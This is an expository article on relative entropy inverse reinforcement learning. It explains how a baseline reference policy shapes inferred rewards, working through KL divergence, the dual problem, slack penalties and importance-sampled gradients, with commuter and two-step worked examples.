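# Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a baseline reference policy

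## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and what a baseline policy adds

Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a record of someone's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each possible action in each situation. The method treats the observed behaviour as a departure from a reference policy, or baseline. Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures the size of that departure. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) introduced the method in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for robots that learn from demonstrations. Later forms of the idea appear in control theory, studies of animal behaviour and the training of language models.

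### A driver going home

A driver goes home from work every evening. The driver's state at any moment is the current stretch of road, and the available actions are the turns at the next junction. The dynamics give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. On a quiet road network, a left turn always leads into the left-hand street, but a skidding car or a robot arm may end up in any of several places. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A complete drive from work to home is a trajectory, written τ.

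Features are the measurable properties of a state and action that the actor might care about. Suppose there are two, minutes on the road and number of turns. The usual assumption is that the reward is linear in the features:

r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + … + θₖfₖ(s, a)

The observer wants to find the weights θ. A feature count is the sum of a feature along a trajectory or, for a policy, the average of that sum over the policy's trajectories. (Many versions discount, so that later steps count for less.) Because the reward is linear in the features, a policy's expected total reward is the weighted sum of its feature counts. Two policies with the same feature counts therefore have the same expected reward whatever the weights are, and much of the field relies on this fact.

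Suppose the driver has three routes. The motorway takes 20 minutes and 4 turns, the main road 19 minutes and 6 turns, and the back streets 18 minutes and 8 turns. If each minute subtracts one point and each turn subtracts half a point, every route scores −22, so a driver with those weights has no reason to prefer any of them.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the task is to find a good policy for a given reward. In the inverse problem, it is to find the reward from the expert policy, π_E, or more often from a handful of trajectories that policy produced. Ng and Russell, who put the problem in this form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), noted that a large set of rewards can make the same policy optimal, which they called degeneracy. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which any commute the driver makes is optimal.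 The same is true of any other constant reward if all trajectories have the same length.

More data does not resolve this ambiguity. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the standard result for experts who choose actions with probability proportional to exponentiated value. Even when the policy and dynamics are fully known, these experts' behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping, which adds the difference in some function of state between successive states. Researchers are still proposing ways to select one of these rewards. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares criterion.

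Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), only wanted a policy that performs about as well as the expert's. Matching the feature counts is enough for that, and they accepted that their algorithm might never find the expert's actual reward. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone interprets the weights as preferences or uses them in a new setting. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a bank that infers its customers' incentives to predict what they will do after the economy changes. Rewards that imply the same past behaviour can lead to different predictions about what customers will do after the change.

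### The maximum entropy answer

Several policies can still match the same feature counts. Suppose the observer knows only that the driver averages 19 minutes and 6 turns. Taking the main road every evening produces those averages, but so does alternating between the motorway and the back streets, or any mixture of the three routes that uses the motorway and the back streets equally often.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a principle from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Among all the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature counts, they chose the one with the highest Shannon entropy. Entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one outcome is certain and log n when n outcomes are equally likely. In the driver example, each route gets a probability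 of one third, which attributes no preference to the driver beyond what the averages show.

With deterministic dynamics the solution always has the same shape:

P(τ) = exp(θ·f_τ) / Z(θ)

Here f_τ is the trajectory's feature counts, and Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one whose reward is a point lower is about 37 per cent as likely. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the expert's feature counts with the current model's, raises the weights of features the expert has more of, lowers the weights of those the expert has less of, and repeats until the counts agree. This also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. When actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues also multiply by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes chance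 has little effect on behaviour.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports a test on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of about 300,000 road segments. The model used 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. The closest alternative, a model that assigns probabilities junction by junction, reached 77.3 per cent. The paper reports this small difference as statistically significant.

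Kim and colleagues point out that a constant reward, such as zero, rationalises every behaviour only in the standard formulation, where any optimal policy will do. Under maximum entropy it predicts random behaviour, so an expert who does anything else needs a non-zero reward. This reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. In the three-route example, weights of zero and weights of −1 and −½ still predict the same thirds. With a different baseline, a zero reward would predict different behaviour.

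### KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x))

The relative entropy of P with respect to the baseline Q is the average of log(P/Q) under P. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if P ever does something to which Q gives no probability, so the baseline can help explain only behaviour within its support, the set of things it does at least occasionally.

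Suppose that over many evenings the driver takes the motorway 70 per cent of the time, the main road 20 and the back streets 10. Against a uniform baseline of one third each, with natural logarithms,

KL = 0.7 log 2.1 + 0.2 log 0.6 + 0.1 log 0.3 ≈ 0.519 − 0.102 − 0.120 ≈ 0.297

If the baseline is instead the general flow of traffic, with 60 per cent on the motorway, 30 per cent on the main road and 10 per cent in the back streets, the same driver's divergence falls to about 0.027. The driver clearly prefers the motorway compared with someone who picks a route at random, but behaves so much like the other commuters that there is hardly anything left to explain.

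The link to maximum entropy takes one line. If Q is uniform over n outcomes then Q(x) = 1/n, and

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (n P(x)) = log n − H(P)

In the example, log 3 ≈ 1.099 and the entropy of the driver's choices is about 0.802, so their difference is again 0.297. For fixed n, the distribution with the highest entropy also has the smallest KL divergence from uniform.

### A uniform baseline is still a baseline

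Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning therefore already has a reference distribution, as the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains. The survey adds that any other prior over trajectories can enter the same model as one more feature, the logarithm of the prior probability, with its weight fixed at one. With a uniform prior, this feature is constant and has no effect.

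But a uniform baseline depends on how the actions are counted. If the map is redrawn to show the back streets as two parallel lanes that meet again at the far end, the driver has four actions and a uniform baseline sends half the traffic through the back streets. The driver's divergence from the baseline rises from 0.297 to 0.515 (if the driver splits the back-street evenings evenly between the lanes), even though the driver uses the back streets as often as before. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, study this situation in ordinary reinforcement learning, where several actions lead to the same next state and a uniform distribution over actions is therefore uneven over next states. They propose a uniform distribution over next states instead, which is sensible for exploration but still depends on a choice of what to count.

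A uniform distribution over actions also differs from a uniform distribution over trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues draw a small network with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first leg. A uniform distribution over paths gives each path a probability of one third. A uniform choice at each junction gives the separate path one half and the other two one quarter each, and the split changes for the return trip. They regard this as a defect of junction-by-junction models, and the criticism is fair for route choice. In this network, an uninformed baseline policy therefore does not give a uniform distribution over trajectories, although *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that such a policy effectively does.

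Maximising entropy is equivalent to staying close to the uniform policy only when every state has the same number of actions. The constant log n doesn't affect the choice at a single junction, but it can affect choices between paths whose states have different numbers of actions. In *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) analyse a network in which one action leads straight to the end and another leads to a state with n further actions, all equally rewarded. An agent that earns an entropy bonus at every step takes the direct action with probability 1/(n+1), because having n actions adds log n, times the weight on the bonus, to the other state's value. If a KL penalty towards the uniform policy replaces the bonus, that extra value disappears and the probability is one half.

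Continuous actions have no natural count, so whether a policy is uniform depends on how they are measured. A driver who picks a speed uniformly between 30 and 60 miles an hour exceeds 45 half the time, but one who picks a pace uniformly between one and two minutes per mile, which is the same range, exceeds 45 a third of the time. The derivation in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) shows that entropy over a continuous space requires a base measure, which is a prior choice of how large each region is. The entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the normalised base measure.

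*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people choose as if they counted routes, by asking 80 online participants to pick a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Other participants saw two more paths on the right, much like the one already there, and 41 per cent of them went left. The exponential model, which counts all four paths separately, predicted 23 per cent. The paper's own model, which discounts similar paths, predicted 47.5 per cent, and the data did not differ significantly from that. This was one simple task with 37 people in the four-path condition, so it hardly settles how humans group their options. But it does show how a wrong baseline can distort an inferred reward. If the exponential model is fitted to the 41 per cent, the left path comes out about twice as desirable (in exponentiated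 reward) as any path on the right, although the control group had shown next to no preference.

Even the Pittsburgh study used a baseline that was not uniform over all paths. To save computation and limit the number of circular routes, Ziebart and colleagues restricted the model to a fixed class of "reasonably good paths". This practical restriction also defines a reference distribution, which gives zero probability to routes outside the class before any training on the taxi data.

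### Where the method came from

Boularias and colleagues made the reference distribution explicit. They recast maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a search for the trajectory distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the one that a baseline policy produces, subject to feature counts close to the expert's. They drew on Relative Entropy Policy Search (Peters et al., 2010), an ordinary reinforcement learning method that uses relative entropy to limit how far each new policy moves from the data already collected. They also drew on generalised maximum entropy estimation (Dudík and Schapire, 2006), which allows a model's averages to differ from the observed ones by up to a set amount. Their stated motivation was practical and had little to do with the meaning of the baseline. Earlier algorithms needed a model of the dynamics or had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem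 at every step, and neither is realistic for a robot with a large or continuous state space. Their version could work from sampled trajectories and did not require the expert to be optimal.

Once the baseline is a free choice, it matters whether the recovered reward leans towards the baseline's behaviour or away from it. In the earlier example, a driver takes the motorway 70 per cent of the time in a town where 60 per cent of drivers do. The method keeps its model of the driver as close to the town's habits as the evidence allows, so the recovered reward might rate the motorway highly because it is popular. But the town's habits already account for most of the driver's motorway evenings before any reward is added, so the reward might reflect only the remainder. The difference matters little while the reward is used with the same reference policy, but it matters a good deal when someone optimises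 the reward alone or with a different reference policy.

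## The optimisation problem over trajectories and its solution

The method of Boularias and colleagues searches over trajectory distributions subject to constraints on feature counts. Solving this problem also gives the reward, because the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on those constraints.

### The constrained problem

All trajectories have the same number of steps, H. An agent that follows the reference policy μ produces each trajectory with probability

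P_μ(τ) = d₀(s₁) ∏ₜ μ(aₜ|sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

where d₀ gives the probabilities of the initial states and T the transition probabilities. Let f_i(τ) be the count of feature i along the trajectory, and f̂_i the average of that count over the expert's demonstrations. The problem is to choose P to

minimise KL(P‖P_μ)

subject to |Σ P(τ)f_i(τ) − f̂_i| ≤ ε_i for every feature i

with probabilities that are non-negative and add up to one. The slack ε_i is the permitted gap between the model's count of feature i and the expert's. If the slack is zero, the model has to match the demonstrations' averages exactly. The unknown is a whole distribution, with one number for every possible trajectory, and no reward appears anywhere in the problem.

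The problem has at most one solution. Any mixture of two distributions that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them, and KL divergence is strictly convex in P, so an equal mixture of two different solutions would have a lower divergence than either. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, proved this for general probability distributions. He also showed that a solution exists if the set of distributions that satisfy the constraints is closed and contains at least one with finite divergence from the reference.

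### From the constraints to a reward

Each slack constraint is really two inequalities, since the model's count may neither fall short of the expert's by more than ε_i nor exceed it by more than ε_i. Each inequality gets its own non-negative multiplier, λ_i⁺ for the shortfall and λ_i⁻ for the excess. The model can't be at both limits at once if the slack is positive, so at least one of the two multipliers is zero at the solution. Writing θ_i for λ_i⁺ − λ_i⁻ therefore makes their sum |θ_i|, and the Lagrangian is

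L = KL(P‖P_μ) − Σᵢ θ_i (Σ P(τ)f_i(τ) − f̂_i) − Σᵢ ε_i|θ_i| + η (Σ P(τ) − 1)

where η is the multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

log (P(τ)/P_μ(τ)) + 1 − Σᵢ θ_i f_i(τ) + η = 0

and solving for P(τ) gives

P_θ(τ) = P_μ(τ) exp(Σᵢ θ_i f_i(τ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) = Σ P_μ(τ) exp(Σᵢ θ_i f_i(τ))

This is exponential tilting, which multiplies each trajectory's probability under the reference policy by an exponential and divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. The exponential is always positive, so the non-negativity constraint is satisfied automatically.

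The sum in the exponent is the trajectory's total reward if each step has reward Σᵢ θ_i f_i(s, a), so the multipliers act as reward weights. Each additional unit of feature i multiplies the ratio of a trajectory's probability to its probability under the reference policy by exp(θ_i). A weight of zero means that the reference policy and the other weights already account for the amount of that feature in the expert's trajectories, though the expert may still care about the feature. When the dynamics are random, the exponential factor also raises the probability of favourable transitions from a given state and action, which no policy can do.

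The solution for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning has the same form but a different reference. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) derives it by minimising the KL divergence from the dynamics alone, without the action probabilities. This is equivalent to using a uniform reference policy if all trajectories have the same length, but not if their lengths differ. For example, with two actions per state and deterministic dynamics, a uniform policy gives a particular sequence of three choices a probability of 1/8 and a single choice 1/2, whereas the dynamics alone give both a weight of one. Boularias and colleagues avoid this difference by fixing the trajectory length H.

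More than one set of reward weights can produce the unique optimal distribution. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that matching the feature counts also determines the weights, but this is true only if no feature is redundant given the others. On the driver's three routes, the number of turns always equals 44 minus twice the number of minutes. Adding one point to the weight on turns and two to the weight on minutes therefore adds 44 points to every route. Dividing by Z cancels this constant, so the distribution stays the same. Similarly, in the simulated race track experiment by Boularias and colleagues, one of the three features equals one in every state. All trajectories have the same count of it, so the demonstrations cannot determine its weight.

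### The dual problem

The solution's form is now known, but not the values of θ. Substituting P_θ back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the weights alone, the dual:

g(θ) = Σᵢ θ_i f̂_i − log Z(θ) − Σᵢ ε_i|θ_i|

The best weights are those that maximise g. This replaces a search over a probability for every trajectory, of which there may be astronomically many, with a search over one number per feature. The function is concave, so it has no false peaks for an algorithm to get stuck on. Its slope in the direction of θ_i is

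f̂_i − Σ P_θ(τ)f_i(τ) − α_i ε_i

where α_i is 1 if θ_i is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. Because |θ_i| has a kink at zero, this is strictly a subgradient there, meaning one of several slopes that a line touching the function at that point could have. Apart from the slack term, it is the familiar comparison between the expert's feature count and the model's. An algorithm that repeatedly moves the weights in this direction, with suitable step sizes, approaches the maximum. Computing the model's count exactly requires the transition probabilities, and when they are unknown Boularias and colleagues estimate the count from sampled trajectories.

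If the reference policy gives every demonstration nonzero probability, the first two terms of the dual g equal the average of log(P_θ(τ)/P_μ(τ)) over the demonstrations. This average measures how much better the tilted model predicts the demonstrations than the reference policy does. Maximising g is therefore maximum likelihood estimation with a penalty on large weights.

### An example with two steps

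Suppose an agent makes two choices between actions a and b, and the only feature is the number of times it chooses b. The reference policy chooses b with probability 0.2 at each step, or 0.4 times per trajectory on average. The expert chooses b 1.2 times on average, and the slack is zero.

Tilting multiplies a trajectory's probability by exp(θ) for every b in it. The two steps are separate here, so Z(θ) = (0.8 + 0.2 exp(θ))², and the model chooses b at each step with probability 0.2 exp(θ) / (0.8 + 0.2 exp(θ)). This probability must be 0.6 to match the expert, so exp(θ) = 6. The weight θ is therefore log 6, or about 1.79, and Z(θ) is 4.

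If the reference policy is uniform instead, the model's probability of b is exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ)). This equals 0.6 when exp(θ) = 1.5, so the weight is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

| Trajectory | Reference policy with b at 0.2 | Tilted by log 6 | Uniform reference policy | Tilted by log 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| a, b | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| b, a | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
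| b, b | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Both versions give the same model of the expert, but their rewards for *b* differ by a factor of more than four. The weights differ by log 4 because the first reference policy chooses *a* four times as often as *b*, and the reward has to make up for that. More demonstrations could not favour either version, since both give every trajectory the same probability. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) states the general point that demonstrations cannot separate an unknown reference policy from the reward without further assumptions.

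The same calculation gives the weight for the driver who takes the motorway 70 per cent of the time in a town where 60 per cent of drivers do. If the only feature is whether the driver takes the motorway, its weight is log((0.7/0.3)/(0.6/0.4)), or about 0.44. Against a baseline that picks each of the three routes equally often, the weight is about 1.54. With the town as the baseline, the recovered reward reflects only how the driver differs from the town, so the weight would be negative for a driver who took the motorway less often than the town does.

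The dual can be solved by gradient ascent on the weight θ. At θ = 0 the model is the reference policy and its count is 0.4, so the slope is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. With a step size of one, θ goes to 0.8, then 1.29, 1.54 and 1.66. The steps get smaller as the model's count approaches 1.2.

At the solution, the KL divergence from the first reference policy is 1.2 log 6 − log 4, or about 0.76. The weight, about 1.79, is also the rate at which this minimum divergence grows with the expert's average count of b. If that count were 1.21 instead of 1.2, the minimum divergence would be about 0.018 (0.01 × 1.79) higher.

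The count of b is all that the model knows about the expert. Suppose the expert in fact always chooses b first, and then chooses it again 20 per cent of the time. That also makes 1.2 on average, but the model still gives 40 per cent of its probability to trajectories that begin with a. Csiszar proved an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem that measures the loss. When the solution has the tilted form and matches the counts exactly, every distribution P with those counts satisfies

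KL(P‖P_μ) = KL(P‖P_θ) + KL(P_θ‖P_μ)

This expert departs from the reference policy by 1.61. The reward accounts for 0.76 of that, slightly less than half, and the remaining 0.85 concerns the order of the actions, which the feature leaves out.

### Slack as a penalty on the weights

Demonstrations are a sample, so their average feature counts differ somewhat from the expert's true ones. A model that matches them exactly also reproduces this sampling error, and the problem worsens as the number of features grows. With a rich enough set of features, the only distribution that matches every average is the empirical distribution of the demonstrations. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) developed the theory of slack for a problem of this kind, estimating where a species lives, sometimes from fewer than a hundred sightings.

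In the dual, slack becomes the term −Σᵢ ε_i|θ_i|, the same L1 penalty that lasso regression uses, which penalises each weight in proportion to its absolute size. If a feature's weight is zero and the model's count is already within ε_i of the expert's, moving the weight in either direction adds more penalty than it gains in the rest of the objective, so the weight stays at exactly zero. Otherwise the weight changes just enough to bring the model's count to the nearer edge of the permitted range. The two-step example shows both cases. With a slack of 0.2, the model only has to choose b once on average, and the weight relative to the first reference policy falls from log 6 to log 4, or about 1.39. Relative to the uniform policy it falls to zero, because that policy already chooses b once on average. With a slack of 0.8, the weight relative to the first reference policy is also zero, because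 that policy's count is then within the permitted range.

Dudík and colleagues point out that these zeros are stable under small changes to the data or the slack, and that a smoothed penalty, without the kink at zero, does not produce them. The L1 penalty also removes some of the ambiguity from redundant features. Weights of zero on minutes and turns predict the same routes as weights of −1 and −½, but only the second pair incurs a penalty.

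To set the slack, Boularias and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the average of n independent, bounded measurements lies far from its true value:

ε_i = R_i √(−log(1 − δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of sampled trajectories, and R_i is the feature's range at a single step multiplied by (1 − γ^(H+1)) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. R_i is therefore roughly the widest range that a trajectory's count could have. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves the slack. Boularias and colleagues call δ a confidence probability but also describe it as an upper bound on the probability of a large error. The formula fits only the first description, since a δ closer to one gives more slack. The formula also covers errors in only one direction and for one feature at a time. Dudík and colleagues cover errors in both directions for all k features together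 by replacing −log(1 − δ) with log(2k/δ), where δ is now the probability of failure. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, adding features increases the slack only slightly.

Slack of this size also gives a guarantee about the model's error on new data. Dudík and colleagues measure this error by log loss, the average of −log P(τ) over new trajectories from the expert. If every feature's sample average is within ε_i of its true value, the fitted model's log loss is at most 2 Σᵢ ε_i|θ*_i| higher than that of any other tilted model with weights θ*.

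Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so with few demonstrations the slack it gives is too large to be of much use. In the two-step example, where the count ranges from 0 to 2, ten demonstrations require a slack of about 0.86 for 95 per cent confidence in both directions. This is more than the gap between the expert and the first reference policy, so the method would return the reference policy and a reward of zero. Reducing the slack to 0.2 takes about 185 demonstrations. The race track experiment used ten demonstrations of 40 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, and the formula at δ = 0.95 gives a slack of about 13 for a feature whose count cannot exceed about 33. In their experiments, Dudík and colleagues made the slack proportional to the feature's sample standard deviation divided by √n, and tuned a single constant for all features. If the constant is one and the expert's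 two choices are independent, ten demonstrations in the two-step example give a slack of about 0.22 and a weight of about 1.35, which seems more sensible given the same evidence.

### Experts who make mistakes

The derivation uses the expert's behaviour only through the averages f̂_i, which exist for any behaviour, however badly it serves the expert's aims. It does not require the expert to maximise a reward. In the two-step example, the expert chooses b only 60 per cent of the time, which would not maximise a reward for b, and the method still finds a model that fits.

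The method guarantees a level of reward similar to the expert's. At the solution, the model's count for a feature is at the lower limit, f̂_i − ε_i, if the feature's weight is positive, and at the upper limit if it is negative. The model's expected reward is therefore exactly Σᵢ ε_i|θ_i| below the demonstrations' average. Boularias and colleagues give this sum as a bound on the difference from the expert. But the demonstrations may differ from the expert's true average by ε_i on each feature, so the safe bound is twice as large. A similar bound holds for any other reward that is linear in the features, including the expert's actual reward if it has that form, even if the recovered weights are quite different.

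The guarantee applies to the tilted distribution. A planner that maximises the reward with the recovered weight of log 6 will always choose b at both steps, whereas the expert did so at most 60 per cent of the time.

### Trajectories outside the support

The solution multiplies P_μ(τ) by a finite number, so a trajectory with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the model, whatever the reward. Dudík and colleagues assume in their theory that the reference is positive everywhere, and they note that one can otherwise restrict the problem to the reference's support.

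In some cases the failure is easy to notice. Suppose the reference policy never chooses b at the first step and chooses it with probability 0.2 at the second. The model can then choose b at most once, so it can never reach the expert's average of 1.2. The constraints have no solution, the dual has no maximum, and the weight grows for as long as the algorithm runs. With a slack of 0.2, the model can satisfy the constraints only by always choosing b at the second step, which a finite weight can approach but never achieve. Dudík and colleagues prove that in such cases the tilted distributions still converge to the right answer even though the weights do not.

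The weight can also be infinite when the reference policy gives every trajectory positive probability. If the expert chooses b at both steps in every demonstration, exact matching requires the model to do the same with probability 1, which no finite weight can achieve. Allowing some slack in the matching keeps the weight finite. With a slack of 0.2 and the original reference policy, the weight is log 36, or about 3.58.

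Other failures do not stop the algorithm from converging. Suppose the reference policy still never begins with b, but the expert chooses b first in 80 per cent of demonstrations and never chooses it second. The expert's count is 0.8, and the model can match it exactly by choosing b at the second step 80 per cent of the time, with a weight of log 16. The dual then has an ordinary maximum and the algorithm converges, yet the model gives zero probability to four-fifths of the demonstrations. The dual does not show this because it depends on the demonstrations only through their feature counts. Checking the probability of each demonstrated action under the reference policy would reveal the problem.

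A reference policy that gives every action at least a small probability avoids both failures but requires larger weights. If the original reference policy chose b once in a thousand steps instead of once in five, matching the expert's 1.2 would still be possible, but the weight on b would rise from 1.79 to about 7.3.

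## Estimating the gradient from samples when the dynamics are unknown

Adjusting the weights requires the model's average count of each feature, Σ P_θ(τ)f_i(τ), which depends on the transition probabilities. For many systems, such as a ball swinging on a string, nobody has an accurate model of them. Boularias and colleagues therefore estimate the sum from trajectories produced by running some policy, and the transition probabilities cancel out of the estimate.

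### Why the transition probabilities cancel

A trajectory's probability is the product of two factors. The first, D(τ), is the probability of the initial state times the probabilities of all the transitions. The second is the probability of the actions. For the reference policy this is μ(τ) = ∏ₜ μ(aₜ|sₜ), so

P_μ(τ) = D(τ) μ(τ)

Suppose the available trajectories come from a different policy, the sampling policy σ, acting in the same environment. Each trajectory τ then has probability D(τ)σ(τ), with the same D.

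Importance sampling uses samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. It weights each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities, so a trajectory that is three times as likely under the model as under the sampling policy counts three times. Writing θ·f_τ for the trajectory's total reward, Σᵢ θ_i f_i(τ), the ratio is

P_θ(τ) / P_σ(τ) = D(τ) μ(τ) exp(θ·f_τ) / (Z(θ) D(τ) σ(τ)) = μ(τ) exp(θ·f_τ) / (Z(θ) σ(τ))

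D(τ) has gone, but Z(θ) is still a sum over all trajectories that involves the transition probabilities. However, Z(θ) is also the average of μ(τ) exp(θ·f_τ)/σ(τ) over the trajectories that σ produces, so the same samples can estimate it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this kind of estimate is unbiased if the sampler gives every trajectory a non-zero probability. With N sampled trajectories, the result is

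w_j = (μ(τ_j) / σ(τ_j)) exp(θ·f_τⱼ)

estimated count of feature i = Σⱼ w_j f_i(τ_j) / Σⱼ w_j

This is a self-normalised estimate, because it divides the weights by their own sum.

The dynamics still affect the estimate because they determine which trajectories occur. If a road is slippery, some of the sampled drives will include skids. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes the samples as implicitly encoding the dynamics. The method is "model-free" in the sense that it needs no transition probabilities, but it needs access to the environment or a good simulator. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) accordingly lists it among the methods that use knowledge of the environment indirectly.

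D(τ) cancels because the reference distribution comes from a policy acting in the same environment. If the reference were uniform over trajectories, D(τ) would appear only in the denominator. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) uses weights of this form, which divide by the sampler's probability for the whole trajectory.

### The algorithm

1. Choose a reference policy μ and a sampling policy σ that can produce every trajectory that μ can.
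2. Run σ in the environment N times. For each trajectory, store the feature counts and the product of the ratios μ(aₜ|sₜ)/σ(aₜ|sₜ).
3. Average the feature counts of the demonstrations to get f̂_i, and set the slack ε_i.
4. Start with all reward weights θ_i at zero.
5. Compute the importance weights w_j and the estimated count of each feature.
6. Add to each θ_i a small step times f̂_i − (estimated count of feature i) − α_i ε_i, where α_i is 1 or −1 as before.
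7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the reward weights settle.

Only step 2 involves the environment. The later steps work with stored numbers.

If the samples are fixed, the algorithm maximises an estimate of the dual in which the average importance weight replaces Z(θ). This estimate is also concave, and it is the dual of the original problem with a different reference distribution, which weights each sampled trajectory in proportion to μ(τ)/σ(τ). The model can therefore assign probability only to sampled trajectories, just as a reference policy restricts it to trajectories in that policy's support.

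### The two-step example with four samples

In the two-step example, the reference policy chooses b with probability 0.2 at each step, and the expert chooses b 1.2 times on average. Suppose θ has reached 1 and a uniform sampling policy has produced each of the four possible trajectories once.

| Trajectory | μ(τ) | σ(τ) | μ(τ)/σ(τ) | exp(θ·f_τ) | Importance weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
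| a, a | 0.64 | 0.25 | 2.56 | 1 | 2.56 | 35% |
| a, b | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.72 | 1.74 | 24% |
| b, a | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.72 | 1.74 | 24% |
| b, b | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 7.39 | 1.18 | 16% |

Two trajectories contain one b and the last contains two, so the estimated count is 0.24 + 0.24 + 2 × 0.16, or about 0.81 without rounding the terms. The exact count is also about 0.81, because at θ = 1 the model chooses b with probability 0.2e/(0.8 + 0.2e) ≈ 0.405 at each of the two steps. With no slack, the slope is 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39, so θ rises. If the algorithm continues with these four samples, it reaches the correct weight, log 6.

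The match is exact only because each trajectory appeared in its expected proportion, which would rarely happen with real samples.

### Reference policy and sampling policy

The reference policy helps define the problem, so a different one generally leads to a different reward. The sampling policy is used only to compute the answer. With enough samples, any sampling policy that covers the reference policy's support leads to the same reward, though some need far more samples than others.

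Omitting the ratio μ(τ)/σ(τ) from the weights makes the sampling policy the reference policy. In the example, the estimated count at θ = 1 would be 1.46 instead of 0.81, and the algorithm would settle on θ = log 1.5, the weight for a uniform reference policy, instead of log 6, however many samples it had. Finn and colleagues report that earlier work suggested dropping importance weights. They show that, in their setting, dropping them makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent, so more samples don't correct it, and fails to recover good reward functions.

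Descriptions of the method often confuse the baseline policy with the sampling policy. The samples can come from a policy other than the baseline, and the algorithm does not estimate the transition function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless says that the learner samples trajectories using the baseline policy and then uses importance sampling to estimate the transition function. The survey also says that guided cost learning keeps updating its baseline policy, but that method updates its sampling policy. The baseline's action probabilities are an input to the calculation, so Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) are also misleading when they write, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, that importance sampling approximates the baseline policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* distinguishes the two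 policies, with the baseline policy in the objective and the sampling policy in the estimate.

The algorithm requires the probability that each policy gives to every sampled action. These probabilities are easy to compute when an engineer has programmed the sampling policy σ. But if the samples are records of other people's driving, σ is unknown and has to be estimated, and any error in the estimate carries over into the weights. Herman and colleagues consider the need for non-expert trajectories from a known policy a disadvantage of the method.

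### Bias and effective sample size

The self-normalised estimate is biased when the number of samples N is finite, even though its numerator and denominator are each unbiased after division by N. With a single sample, the importance weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's feature count, whatever θ is. In the example, the average estimate from one uniformly sampled trajectory is therefore 1.0, the uniform policy's count, instead of 0.81. The average is about 0.91 with two samples and 0.83 with ten. The bias pulls the estimate towards the sampling policy's feature count and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

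The random error is usually larger than the bias because it shrinks only as 1/√N. With 100 samples at θ = 1, the standard error is about 0.07 and the bias is about 0.002.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) show in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* that, for any quantity between −1 and 1, both the bias and the mean squared error are at most 4ρ/N, where ρ is the average, under the sampling distribution, of the squared ratio of target to sampling probability. ρ equals one if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Here ρ is about 1.07, so the bound on the bias is 4.3/N, more than twenty times the actual bias of about 0.19/N.

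A common check on the weights is the effective sample size. If W_j is sample j's share of the total weight, this is

ESS = 1 / Σⱼ W_j²

The effective sample size equals N when all samples have equal weight and 1 when one sample has all the weight. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that it is about N/ρ. For the four trajectories in the table it is 3.7, so the uneven weights reduce it only slightly from 4.

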